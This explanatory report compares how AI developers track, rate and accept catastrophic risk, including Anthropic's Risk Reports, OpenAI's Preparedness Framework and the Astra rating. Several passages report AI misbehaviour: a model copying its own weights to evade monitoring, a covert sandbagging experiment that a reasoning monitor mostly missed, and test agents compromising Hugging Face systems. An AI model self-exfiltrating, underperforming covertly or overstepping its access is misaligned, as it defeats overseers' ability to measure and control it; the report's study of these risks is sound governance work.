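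The same chapter comes closest to individual register entries. It divides sabotage into eight pathways and grades the factors that reduce the danger from each as weak, moderate or strong. One pathway is close to SEC-07, except that the model itself copies its weights to an outside server and runs there without monitoring. Anthropic grades its internal monitoring and the model's apparent lack of inclination to escape as moderate protection, and its additional security on the weights as weak. It thinks monitoring would more likely than not catch a failed attempt in time for the company to add further safeguards.

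Unlike a plain list of controls, the grades show which controls Anthropic trusts most, and they give outsiders something specific to dispute.

METR (2026) disputed one of the overall ratings after reviewing the February chapter on automated research with access to some non-public material. It concluded that the report did not adequately support its rating of very low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), written after Anthropic published a second report in August, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in place on 15 July was low. It also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. For this one risk, the evidence is of the strongest kind, because an outsider has compared the published claim with private records.

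### What the February report missed

Anthropic's August report disclosed a serious gap in the earlier one, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on any traffic through Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where contractors test and rate its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic relied on outside vendors to vet these people, and many of the vendors could not have screened out a would-be attacker. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off logging, so reviewers never saw dangerous conversations.

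Anthropic later used one of its models to search the affected conversations, and the model flagged 1,197 as high risk. Most came from Anthropic's own teams or from exercises in which people tried to provoke dangerous answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

The February report listed biological weapons as one of its four risks and real-time filters as one of the safeguards. It did not cover the possibility that the filters might not be running on the feedback platforms. Anthropic now rates the risk that its models posed in February as low, but the rating it published at the time was very low.

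A register might not have prevented this. If the entry for biological weapons had only listed "real-time filters" as a control, it would have contained the same mistake. An entry that also recorded the share of traffic passing through the filters would have been more likely to prevent it, because someone would have had to find out why the figure was below 100%.

The August report disclosed a second incident on the same platforms. A few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that gives software access to a model, and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the models they used included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, without its biological filters. Nobody took model weights. SEC-07 is invented, but contractors' access is evidently a real source of risk for a developer.

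Anthropic also raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Misalignment here means a model acting on aims its developer did not intend. The Next Web adds that Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but chose the higher rating to reflect uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Senior staff disagreed about the change. If Anthropic had stated the probability that separates the two ratings, they would at least have been arguing about the same quantity, and outsiders could have judged the result.

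These disclosures are some of the best public evidence that Anthropic revisits its risk assessments and corrects them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of the reports, credits Anthropic with revealing alarming information that it did not have to disclose. He also notes that the August report is 186 pages long. Directors would struggle to use a document that long as a register, which lets them scan one line per risk and see what has changed since the last meeting.

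### Owners, review dates and the Roadmap

The February summary has no row for a risk owner. Under version 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic's experts draft each report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, then approve it. They are answerable for the assessment as a whole, which is different from making one named person answerable for a single safeguard, such as the filters on the feedback platforms.

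The reports have something like a review date. Anthropic must publish a report every three to six months, covering its models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. It must also publish a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than any it has already analysed. Each report has to explain notable changes in safeguards since the last one. A reader can compare successive reports much as a director compares successive versions of a register, although all risks are on the same timetable, even those that change quickly.

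The Frontier Safety Roadmap, which Anthropic organises into security, safeguards, alignment and policy, has dates for individual tasks. One goal, preserved in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), was to build an internal method for finding ways around the filters on chemical and biological weapons that matched or beat the combined efforts of the outsiders Anthropic pays to find them. Anthropic set the goal in February 2026 with a target of 1 January 2027, and expressed moderate confidence in meeting it. It completed the work on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with the outsiders' results from April to September.

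The task, target date and status resemble the response and status fields of a register. However, the policy describes Roadmap goals as "not hard commitments", and the Roadmap groups them by area of work. A register would link the task to the risk it is meant to reduce and record a new residual rating once the task was finished, so that a director could see whether the work had reduced the risk enough.

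### How the published tools compare with a register

The table below compares each tool with the main fields of a risk register. A dash marks a field that the tool itself lacks, though the company may cover the subject elsewhere in its framework.

| Field | Nvidia's repository and formula | Cohere's ratings | Meta's scenario table | Anthropic's Risk Reports | Anthropic's Roadmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
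| Cause | Hazards mapped to assets, contents private | — | Threat scenarios and enabling capabilities | Threat models, some divided into pathways | — |
| Consequence | Severity score | Severity, low to very high | Catastrophic outcomes | Described for each risk | — |
| Rating before and after safeguards | Formula, but no published scores | Likelihood and severity, with no separate before and after | — | After safeguards only, in words | — |
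| Controls | — | — | — | Listed and discussed, some graded by strength | Planned improvements |
| Owner | — | — | — | Two executives approve the whole report | — |
| Review date | — | — | — | New report every three to six months | Target date for each goal |

Anthropic's two documents together cover most of the fields. The clearest omissions are a rating before safeguards and an owner for each risk. A developer could easily have both in an internal version, so the actual gaps may be smaller than the table suggests.

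### SaferAI's scores for risk tracking

SaferAI's scores may make registers seem more common than this. On its criterion for tracking risks, OpenAI and Nvidia score 75%, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta score 50%. A score of 75% means a framework covers the practice well and in substantial detail, with minor gaps, while 50% means it takes a structured approach but has important gaps. Both scores are high for a study in which the median overall score is 18%.

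A company can track risks without keeping a register. For example, it might test every new model for the ability to help make biological weapons, compare the results with those of earlier models and report them to executives. This would track one risk over time but would not record unrelated ones, such as those from contractors' laptops. OpenAI's former scorecard and the reports that replaced it track risks by category, concentrating on a few kinds of dangerous capability.

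The scores cover only published frameworks, so a developer with an excellent private register and a terse framework could score below one that promised a tracking system and never built it. Anthropic's 50% applies to version 2.2 of its policy, which did not yet require Risk Reports.

### Risks missing from the lists

Even a register with complete fields is of little use for a risk that nobody has entered. Developers score poorly on identifying risks, with a median of 16% in Stelling and colleagues' assessment. OpenAI scores highest at 32%, and Cohere, Microsoft and Naver score lowest at 7%. A framework that combined the best practice from every company would score only 47%.

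In nine of the twelve frameworks, the developer monitors two to four areas of risk, usually cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. Google DeepMind is the only developer to cover all four that Stelling and colleagues look for. OpenAI scores highest on this criterion, at 63%, partly because it divides loss of control into narrower risks, such as a model copying itself or hiding its abilities during tests.

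Developers keep their lists short partly on purpose, because safety frameworks exist to deal with the most severe risks. Anthropic says its usage policy and other teams address other concerns. The lack of reasons for leaving risks out is harder to defend. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 score above 10% for explaining their exclusions. OpenAI and Meta publish criteria for including a risk, such as plausibility and severity, but do not explain why the excluded risks fail to meet them.

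Cohere is unusually open about which risks it excludes, namely radiological and nuclear risks and the risk of AI acting autonomously or copying itself. Its reason is that research into their likelihood is immature and often lacks clear theories of how the harm would occur. But a poorly understood risk can stay on a register with an uncertain rating, so that someone remembers to look at it again. Anthropic does this with new types of weapon, calling the threat "inherently uncertain" but still giving it a chapter and a rating.

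No developer commits in its framework to a process for finding new areas of risk, and every company scores between 0 and 10% on this point. Amazon and G42 indicate that red-teaming, in which people attack a system to expose its weaknesses, may reveal new risks. Nvidia says that it may test for "emerging risks". None of the three describes a search for risks outside the existing categories, and no developer commits to using red-team findings to update its risk models.

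The EU Code of Practice requires more. According to a comparison by the Future of Life Institute (2025), signatories must follow a structured process to list their systemic risks, using information beyond any single model and analysing where the risks come from. Anthropic's newer policy also requires each Risk Report to give the criteria for choosing which catastrophic risks to assess. That should make exclusions easier to question, but it does not reveal risks the company has not identified.

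A company can also miss a new route to a harm that is already on its list. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August addresses this for misalignment, and one of the eight claims in its argument is that the company's threat modelling is sufficient. The feedback platforms are a reason for caution about any such claim. Biological weapons were on Anthropic's list throughout the eleven months when the filters were off, and the company learned of the contractors' misuse of the API key from an outside tip. Anthropic concluded that the discovery pointed to an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

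## What did OpenAI's preparedness scorecard record, and what replaced it?

OpenAI's scorecard was a table that rated a model's dangerous abilities before and after safeguards. In April 2025 the company replaced it with two internal reports, and it publishes some of their contents when it releases a major model. The published ratings form a record over time. For example, OpenAI's most capable models went from below "High" in cybersecurity in April 2025 to "Critical" in September 2026. But OpenAI has changed the categories, the definitions and many of the tests, and it no longer publishes a rating of the risk that remains after safeguards.

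### The 2023 scorecard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, which included a model's ability to copy itself and gain resources. Each category had four levels, defined by what a model could do. The table summarises the cybersecurity levels and the rule that applied if a model was still at each level with its safeguards in place.

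| Level | What the model can do | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Help with side tasks such as translation and data analysis | OpenAI may release it |
| Medium | Make attackers much more productive, for example by doubling their speed on key tasks | OpenAI may release it |
| High | Develop valuable attacks on well-protected targets without human help, or carry out a whole operation from a detailed plan | OpenAI may develop it further but not release it |
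| Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws across all software projects without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal | OpenAI may do neither |

One category was enough to trigger these rules. A model rated High or above before safeguards also required stronger security against theft.

For the first rating, OpenAI planned to test versions of the model without safeguards, including some trained for the misuse in question. It would then run the same tests on the safeguarded model. It promised to test often enough to catch any significant change in ability, and to send executives and the board a monthly report.

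The beta included a sample scorecard with invented ratings. It rated persuasion Medium before safeguards, because the hypothetical model could write as persuasively as a typical newspaper columnist, and Low afterwards, because the model's writing was no more persuasive than a poor article. The scorecard also listed tests below the ratings, such as whether the model could write a phishing email that tricked employees into giving up their passwords. A completed scorecard would show which abilities OpenAI had tested, roughly how dangerous it considered them and whether the safeguards had reduced them, but not how likely anyone was to misuse the model or how close it was to the next level.

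OpenAI's two ratings resembled the inherent and residual ratings in a risk register, but they measured only a model's abilities, not how many people might try to misuse it or how often they would succeed. In SEC-07, the invented register entry, by contrast, the controls lowered the score by making theft of model weights less likely.

Running the same tests twice would also miss some reductions in risk. The beta suggested that OpenAI could reduce risk by releasing a model only to trusted users. Even if this worked well, the model's test scores would stay the same.

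### The 2025 revision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, dropped the Low and Medium levels. OpenAI explained that these levels had played no practical part in its preparedness work, and the 2023 release rule did treat them alike. They could still have been useful to outsiders, because a rise from Low to Medium would have shown that a danger was growing before it affected any decision, which is the purpose of a risk indicator. Under version 2, an almost harmless model and one just short of High get the same result. In the first system card under version 2, for the models o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI reported only that neither model reached High in any category.

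OpenAI also changed the categories and now gives ratings only in "Tracked Categories". It studies "Research Categories" but has not set High and Critical levels for them.

| Category in 2023 | Treatment since April 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Still rated |
| CBRN threats | Biological and chemical threats still rated; nuclear and radiological threats moved to research |
| Persuasion | Outside the framework; OpenAI relies on rules for its models and users, and on investigations of misuse |
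| Model autonomy | Self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research) still rated; self-replication and long-range autonomy moved to research |

To qualify for a rating, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what older tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said it could not fully study nuclear weapons outside a classified setting. It said it removed persuasion because the risks did not fit its definition of severe harm.

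The sample scorecard also had a row for "unknown unknowns", rated Low, and in the beta OpenAI promised to keep searching for new kinds of catastrophic risk. The promise was more valuable than the rating, because nobody can test a model for a danger they have not thought of. Version 2 provides for periodic reviews of the categories but has no dedicated search.

### Capabilities Reports and Safeguards Reports

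OpenAI prepares a Capabilities Report before it releases a model that the framework covers. The report contains the results of automated tests and anything that affects how to interpret them. For each test, OpenAI chooses in advance a score that would suggest the model has reached High or Critical. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, which decides whether the model has reached the level or needs closer study, which could include expert testing or laboratory trials.

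OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement of version 2, describes Capabilities Reports as the new name for the scorecard. However, they cover only the first of its two ratings. The second is now the subject of a Safeguards Report, which has four parts:

- the ways in which releasing the model could lead to severe harm, each matched to the safeguards against it
- evidence of how well those safeguards work
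- an assessment of the residual risk
- any notable limits to the information

This is closer to a risk register than the scorecard was, because it links each danger to its controls. It also addresses the gap in the old method, which OpenAI now calls "flawed". For example, a check on users' identities can have its own test and required result.

OpenAI's decision-makers now get a better assessment of risk, but outsiders can't see most of this improvement. The Safety Advisory Group receives both reports and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which decides. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, its evaluations in each category and its reasons for releasing the model. If the model is beyond the High threshold, it also promises to publish information about safeguards. It may summarise or redact this material, and it does not promise to publish the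 assessment of residual risk. The public has therefore lost the crude rating it used to get of the risk after safeguards.

A rating also binds OpenAI less than it may appear to. Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) studied which actions version 2 demands, encourages, allows or refuses, and concluded in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* that it guarantees no mitigation practices. One clause lets OpenAI lower its requirements if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and announce the change. It must also remain more protective than the other developer. Even so, a High rating could require weaker safeguards next year than it does today.

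### The "Critical" rating for Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical cybersecurity rating for Astra, an unreleased model, under the framework. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) and released the model two days later. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach that level. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the following ratings.

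| Category | Rating | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Critical | Astra found unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system and built working attacks on both |
| Biological and chemical | High | It passed OpenAI's chosen score on three of four tests of laboratory knowledge, and on none of four tests for Critical |
| Self-improvement | Below High | It fixed 78% of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research, short of the score that would suggest High |

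The cyber rating relied on expert judgement as well as test scores. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into attacks, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the answers in training. In a more demanding trial, experts gave Astra a goal and standard tools, then supervised it without offering ideas. It broke into a browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra adapted its attack to the official release in another 12 hours.

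Outside testing gave less clear results. Irregular, a security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI could have used that result to argue for a High rating but chose the more serious one, which is some evidence that it does not simply pick the most convenient rating.

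The two lower ratings need more caution, because they would understate Astra's abilities if it had deliberately done badly on the tests. In an experiment, OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the cases, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that tried to underperform covertly. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment does not show that it held back on the tests behind its ratings.

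### What "Critical" required

Version 2 did not specify which safeguards a Critical model would need. It required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified them, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on version 2, had already noted that the response to Critical was missing.

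*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training of its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. The rating was not the only reason for the delay, because the two-week pause followed a separate incident in which OpenAI's agents taking a cybersecurity test compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Once OpenAI suspected that Astra was Critical, it also stopped any internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security requirements. Smaller-scale training continued, and the large run restarted on 28 August, four days before OpenAI confirmed the rating.

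Whether this satisfied the framework depends on what "specified" means. OpenAI could argue that its new requirements for isolation, encryption and monitoring were the missing Critical standard, and that it stopped anything that did not meet them. But on 18 August it still described revising the framework as future work, and Astra's system card, published in September, uses the same two criteria for Critical as version 2. Outsiders can read about the new safeguards, but version 2 contains no standard for judging whether they are enough.

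Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI would have had to bring Astra's rating after safeguards down to Medium before releasing it. Version 2 requires only that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI decided that they did. The system card's public summary of the Safeguards Report gives a good deal of evidence. For example, Astra refused 91.5% of a set of prompts designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also limited access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. In risk register terms, the public has something like an inherent rating of Critical and a residual rating of "acceptable", with no level given.

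### Comparing ratings over time

OpenAI's ratings under version 2 allow rough comparisons between models. In cybersecurity, OpenAI rated o3 and o4-mini below High in April 2025 and first treated a model as High in February 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol was also rated High, before Astra reached Critical. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models released later in September, were rated High. Because version 2 has only two named levels, the ratings cannot show whether GPT-6 Sol is more dangerous than GPT-5.6 Sol.

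Comparisons with the 2023 scale are less reliable because the same level names now have different meanings. In the beta, one way to reach Critical in cybersecurity was to find and exploit flaws across all software projects. Version 2 requires this only for "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI's description of Astra fits the newer wording, but the model might not have met the older one.

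For biological weapons, the change went the other way. A model that enabled anyone to make a known weapon counted as Critical in 2023, but in version 2 that ability alone counts only as High. These changes mattered little at first, since OpenAI stated in April 2025 that none of its models was yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology or cybersecurity. Its models have since reached both levels, so the changes now matter more.

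Test scores offer more detail, but they can be compared across fewer models because OpenAI changes its tests. For Astra, it retired three earlier cybersecurity assessments, two of them because models had become too good for the results to be informative. It also replaced two of its three biological tests for Critical after finding, among other problems, that some versions of the model could get a clue to the answers from the name of a file setting. These are sensible reasons to change a test. OpenAI also runs many of the new tests on the previous model, so readers can usually compare a model with its predecessor. On a new test of breaking through software barriers, for example, Astra succeeded on 10 of 22 targets and GPT-5.6 Sol on one. But models several generations apart may have no test in common.

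Since May 2026, OpenAI has also had a second scale. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the requirements of SB 53 and the EU Code, divides abilities into Tiers 1 to 3. OpenAI (2026) still describes the Preparedness Framework as the "foundation" of its approach, and the ratings in Astra's card use the older levels. For cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons, Tiers 2 and 3 closely match High and Critical. Loss of control has its own tiers, which depend on whether a model can deceive people and evade monitoring. A model could therefore be below High for self-improvement on the older scale and still reach Tier 2 for loss of control on the newer one.

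The newer framework has two features familiar from risk management. OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, CBRN threats and loss of control, although the published tiers describe only what models can do. It also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models.

In 2023, OpenAI planned to rate persuasion on four levels, but it removed the category from the Preparedness Framework in 2025. The new framework lists harmful manipulation, which overlaps with persuasion, as a risk but has no tiers for it. OpenAI now calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory".

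## Have frontier developers stated how much risk they will accept?

No frontier developer appears to have published a complete risk tolerance. Several describe the harms they most want to prevent, and xAI and OpenAI put figures on them, but none states how likely those harms would have to be for it to hold back a model. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI also let the amount of risk they will accept depend partly on what their competitors do. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause unilaterally if its safeguards were not ready.

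### Harms that developers want to prevent

The table below gives the closest statement in each company's framework and the test the company uses to decide whether to accept a risk. The wording for Anthropic comes from version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and the wording for Google DeepMind comes from version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The wording for xAI and Meta comes from the versions that Stelling and colleagues assessed. The Future of Life Institute's July *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that both companies have published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approach, so their current wording may differ.

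| Framework | Harm it names | Test for accepting the risk |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, August 2025 | Over 100 deaths, or damage above $1 billion, through weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure | xAI may shut a system down if its risks are "material and unjustifiable" |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
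| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Over 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage or losses, from one incident | Remaining risk is "within acceptable levels", with safety margins |
| Meta, version assessed by Stelling and colleagues | A list of catastrophic outcomes, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud | Safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate levels" |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | The most severe harms, such as "fundamental destabilization of global systems" | Benefits justify the risk |
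| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | "Significant" and "severe" harm from misuse, misalignment or automated AI research | Remaining risk is at "an acceptable level" |

OpenAI's two sets of figures differ widely. An attack that killed 200 people with a model's help would count as severe under the Frontier Governance Framework, but would fall well short of the thousands of deaths in the Preparedness Framework. The Frontier Governance Framework is the newer document, and its lower figures match those in SB 53. The figures help to define which dangers OpenAI manages under each framework, but they don't limit how much danger it will accept.

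xAI's figures cover only misuse by people. Stelling and colleagues found no tolerance for loss of control, so if a model escaped its developer's control and caused 1,000 deaths without anyone directing it, the stated threshold would not apply.

Meta scored highest for describing a tolerance in words, at 75%, because it names outcomes "we must strive to prevent" for each area of risk it covers. But words like "widespread" are vague. Two executives could agree that a model would help fraudsters steal $2 billion and still disagree about whether that was widespread economic damage.

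Anthropic has moved from a ceiling on risk to a comparison of risks and benefits. In version 2.2 of its policy, quoted by Stelling and colleagues, Anthropic promised safeguards that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". Version 3.4 instead requires each Risk Report to explain whether Anthropic believes the benefits justify the risks, and if so why. The two tests can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and would also greatly speed up medical research. A company with a 1% ceiling could not release it, but a company that weighs risks against benefits might.

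Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, set no "explicit risk acceptance criteria" for misalignment because the company considered its misalignment levels exploratory. Version 3.1 sets conditions for releasing a model that has reached the new misalignment level, or for using it internally in a high-risk way. Google DeepMind must first judge either that safeguards have reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level or that the model is very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. In either case, it must also consider the model's security adequate.

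These conditions describe the evidence Google DeepMind will consider, such as how well its safeguards work and how severe related events have been. But they contain no figure for acceptable risk, so in practice the company judges whether a risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis, and says that safeguards should be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation".

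### Why a severity needs a probability

Two firms could publish identical statements naming 1,000 deaths as the harm they want to prevent, yet accept very different levels of risk. One might accept a 1 in 100 chance of that harm each year, and the other 1 in 100,000. That is 10 expected deaths a year for the first firm (1,000 × 1/100) and 0.01 for the second (1,000 × 1/100,000). Over ten years, the first firm would have almost a 10% chance of causing the disaster, compared with about 1 in 10,000 for the second.

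The missing number matters when the firms decide whether to release a model. If each has a new model with an estimated 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing those deaths, the first firm can release it and the second must hold it back. Nobody could predict either decision from the published statement or tell afterwards whether the firm had kept to its limit.

Most of the published figures give a minimum size of harm but no maximum. "Over 100 deaths" includes both an attack that kills 101 people and a pandemic that kills a million. A company that accepts a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of 100 deaths accepts 0.1 expected deaths a year. To accept no more than that from a disaster that kills a million people, it would have to keep the yearly chance at or below 1 in 10 million. A full risk tolerance would therefore need several limits, with lower probabilities for larger harms.

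Companies have a reason for avoiding these numbers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) notes that nuclear engineers can often estimate risks from past component failure rates. AI developers have no comparable history, so their estimates are mostly qualitative, and any numbers often come from asking experts.

This makes it hard to measure a risk, but a company can set a limit before it can measure precisely. It might accept no more than a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a given disaster, and hold a model back if experts' estimates come close to that figure. Staff might adjust their estimates to fit the limit, but outside reviewers could at least look for this.

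OpenAI is probably the best placed to publish a maximum acceptable probability of harm, because it already says it estimates that probability in three areas. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI says it considers "the scale and probability of harm" when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. It also records why it considers the risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions could make that reasoning fail. The framework's section on accepting risk gives no maximum probability, so outsiders could not compare OpenAI's estimates with a limit even if OpenAI published those estimates.

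Stelling and colleagues give two further reasons to state a tolerance. First, a company without one still accepts some risk, but it sets the amount indirectly through its choice of safeguards, which makes it hard for outsiders to examine. Second, an explicit limit makes it obvious when a company lowers its standards. If a firm changed its limit from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, anyone could see that it would now accept a hundred times as much risk, whereas a change from "severe" to "significant" is much harder to interpret.

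### SaferAI's scores for risk tolerance

Almost all the companies in SaferAI's study scored below 10% for setting a risk tolerance. The exceptions were Meta at 22%, OpenAI at 16% and xAI at 13%.

No company combined a severity with a probability. Meta, OpenAI and Magic scored highest on this point, at 10% each. OpenAI and Magic earned credit for defining severe harm partly in numbers, and Meta for hoping to encourage research into quantifying risks and benefits.

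No company documented how it had set its tolerance either. SaferAI scores developers on whether they seek guidance from regulators or the public, and on whether they explain any departure from the norms of other industries, such as accepting a greater chance of disaster than aviation regulators allow. Google DeepMind received 10% for seeking guidance because it draws on outside research and information from industry forums. Nearly every other score on these two points was zero.

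The lack of consultation contrasts with the view of the companies' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum argues that developers can be open about their thresholds and how they make decisions, but that deciding which risks are worth the benefits requires public debate and a wide range of views.

xAI once scored much higher. The Future of Life Institute published scores in July 2025, on nearly the same criteria, that gave xAI 57% for setting a risk tolerance. This included 50% for combining severity with probability, on which the other four companies it listed all scored zero. xAI replaced its draft framework the following month. The new version probably explains most of the fall to 13%, since OpenAI's score stayed at 16% and Meta's only slipped from 24% to 22%. At least one developer had therefore published something closer to a full tolerance, and then replaced it with something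 vaguer.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both since replaced the versions that were scored. Google DeepMind might now gain some credit for its conditions on misalignment. Neither new version would get much credit for combining severity with probability, because neither gives a maximum probability for any harm.

### Limits that depend on competitors

Many frameworks compare a new model with tools that people can already use, which is a reasonable way to find out how much difference the model makes. Microsoft considers how much a model adds to existing tools and information, and Amazon looks for a material improvement over public research and existing tools. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI go further and let a competitor's choices affect which safeguards they require or which risks they accept.

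The clause described earlier lets OpenAI lower its requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. In the version that Stelling and colleagues assessed, Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" one of its threat scenarios. The threshold would therefore not apply if a competitor's model already made the same attack possible, even though a second source could make the attack easier to carry out.

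When deciding whether to release a model, Google DeepMind considers what other public models can do and how well their developers have protected them. It reasons that a release probably adds little risk if similar models have few safeguards. It may also consider its protection of model weights adequate if it matches what others do for comparable models. Google DeepMind had already said in version 2.0 of its framework, quoted by the Frontier Model Forum, that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on" whether others adopted similar ones. Stelling and colleagues found that version 3.0 extended the idea to decisions about release.

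Anthropic's version 2.2 allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection. Version 3.4 still allows Anthropic to argue that its models add little to a risk that others create anyway, but it has to do more to justify the argument. If it judges that the industry's models pose a high risk and relies partly on this argument to go ahead, its Risk Report must cover:

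- how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors
- how that comparison affected its assessment of the risk
- any benefits of continuing
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if it adds little to the risk from other developers' models. This should make it harder to present a dangerous model as safe just because competing models are equally dangerous.

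The Frontier Model Forum sees problems with both fixed and relative limits. A fixed limit could be the level of risk that existed in 2023, for example. This standard would be clear and consistent, but it could put a careful company at a disadvantage if others used weaker safeguards, and companies might be unable to keep to it without industry-wide standards. A relative limit, which restricts the extra risk from each model, can adapt to changing conditions. However, it allows what the Forum calls "risk creep", in which many small increases add up to a large one. An irresponsible developer can also raise the baseline for everyone by releasing a risky model.

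Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe starts at 1 in 1,000, and each developer's limit allows a new model to raise it by up to a tenth of its current level. After ten releases, the chance could be 2.6 times as high (1.1¹⁰), and after twenty-five almost eleven times as high, even if every developer kept to its limit.

The Forum suggests that developers could promise to be at least as strict as the current industry baseline and share enough information about their safeguards for others to do the same. That might stop one company from being less strict than the rest, but it would not stop them all from becoming less strict together. A developer could avoid this by publishing two limits, one for the total risk from AI and one for what its own model may add. If competitors pushed the total past the first limit, the developer might still decide that stopping alone would achieve nothing, but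 it would have to admit that the total risk had passed a level it once called unacceptable.

### Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause commitment

In the first version of its policy, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes this commitment and the rewrite that followed. The promise gave no figure for acceptable risk, but outsiders at least knew what Anthropic would do if its safeguards fell short.

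Version 3.0 replaced it with narrower commitments in February 2026. Under the current policy, Anthropic must delay models capable of automating or dramatically accelerating AI research in two situations:

- Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors. It will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
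- Every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, has strong safety measures. Anthropic will delay until its own measures are at least as good, as far as it can tell.

Neither commitment covers a close race in which one competitor has weak safeguards, which is when the pressure to continue would probably be greatest. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations too. In April 2026, it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate. But it always had that freedom, and the old policy was valuable because it limited when Anthropic could continue.

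When it announced the change, Anthropic said its capability thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results remained ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time the studies finish.

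Anthropic also said it had hoped that governments would act as models became more dangerous, but they had moved slowly and prioritised competitiveness and economic growth. It said some of the safeguards it expected to need for future models might be impossible for one company to achieve, and cited a report by the research organisation RAND that described security against the most capable attackers as "currently not possible".

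Anthropic argues more broadly that the risk to society depends on every developer. If careful companies pause and others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the careful ones lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. It could have technically kept its promise by making the next level of safeguards easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

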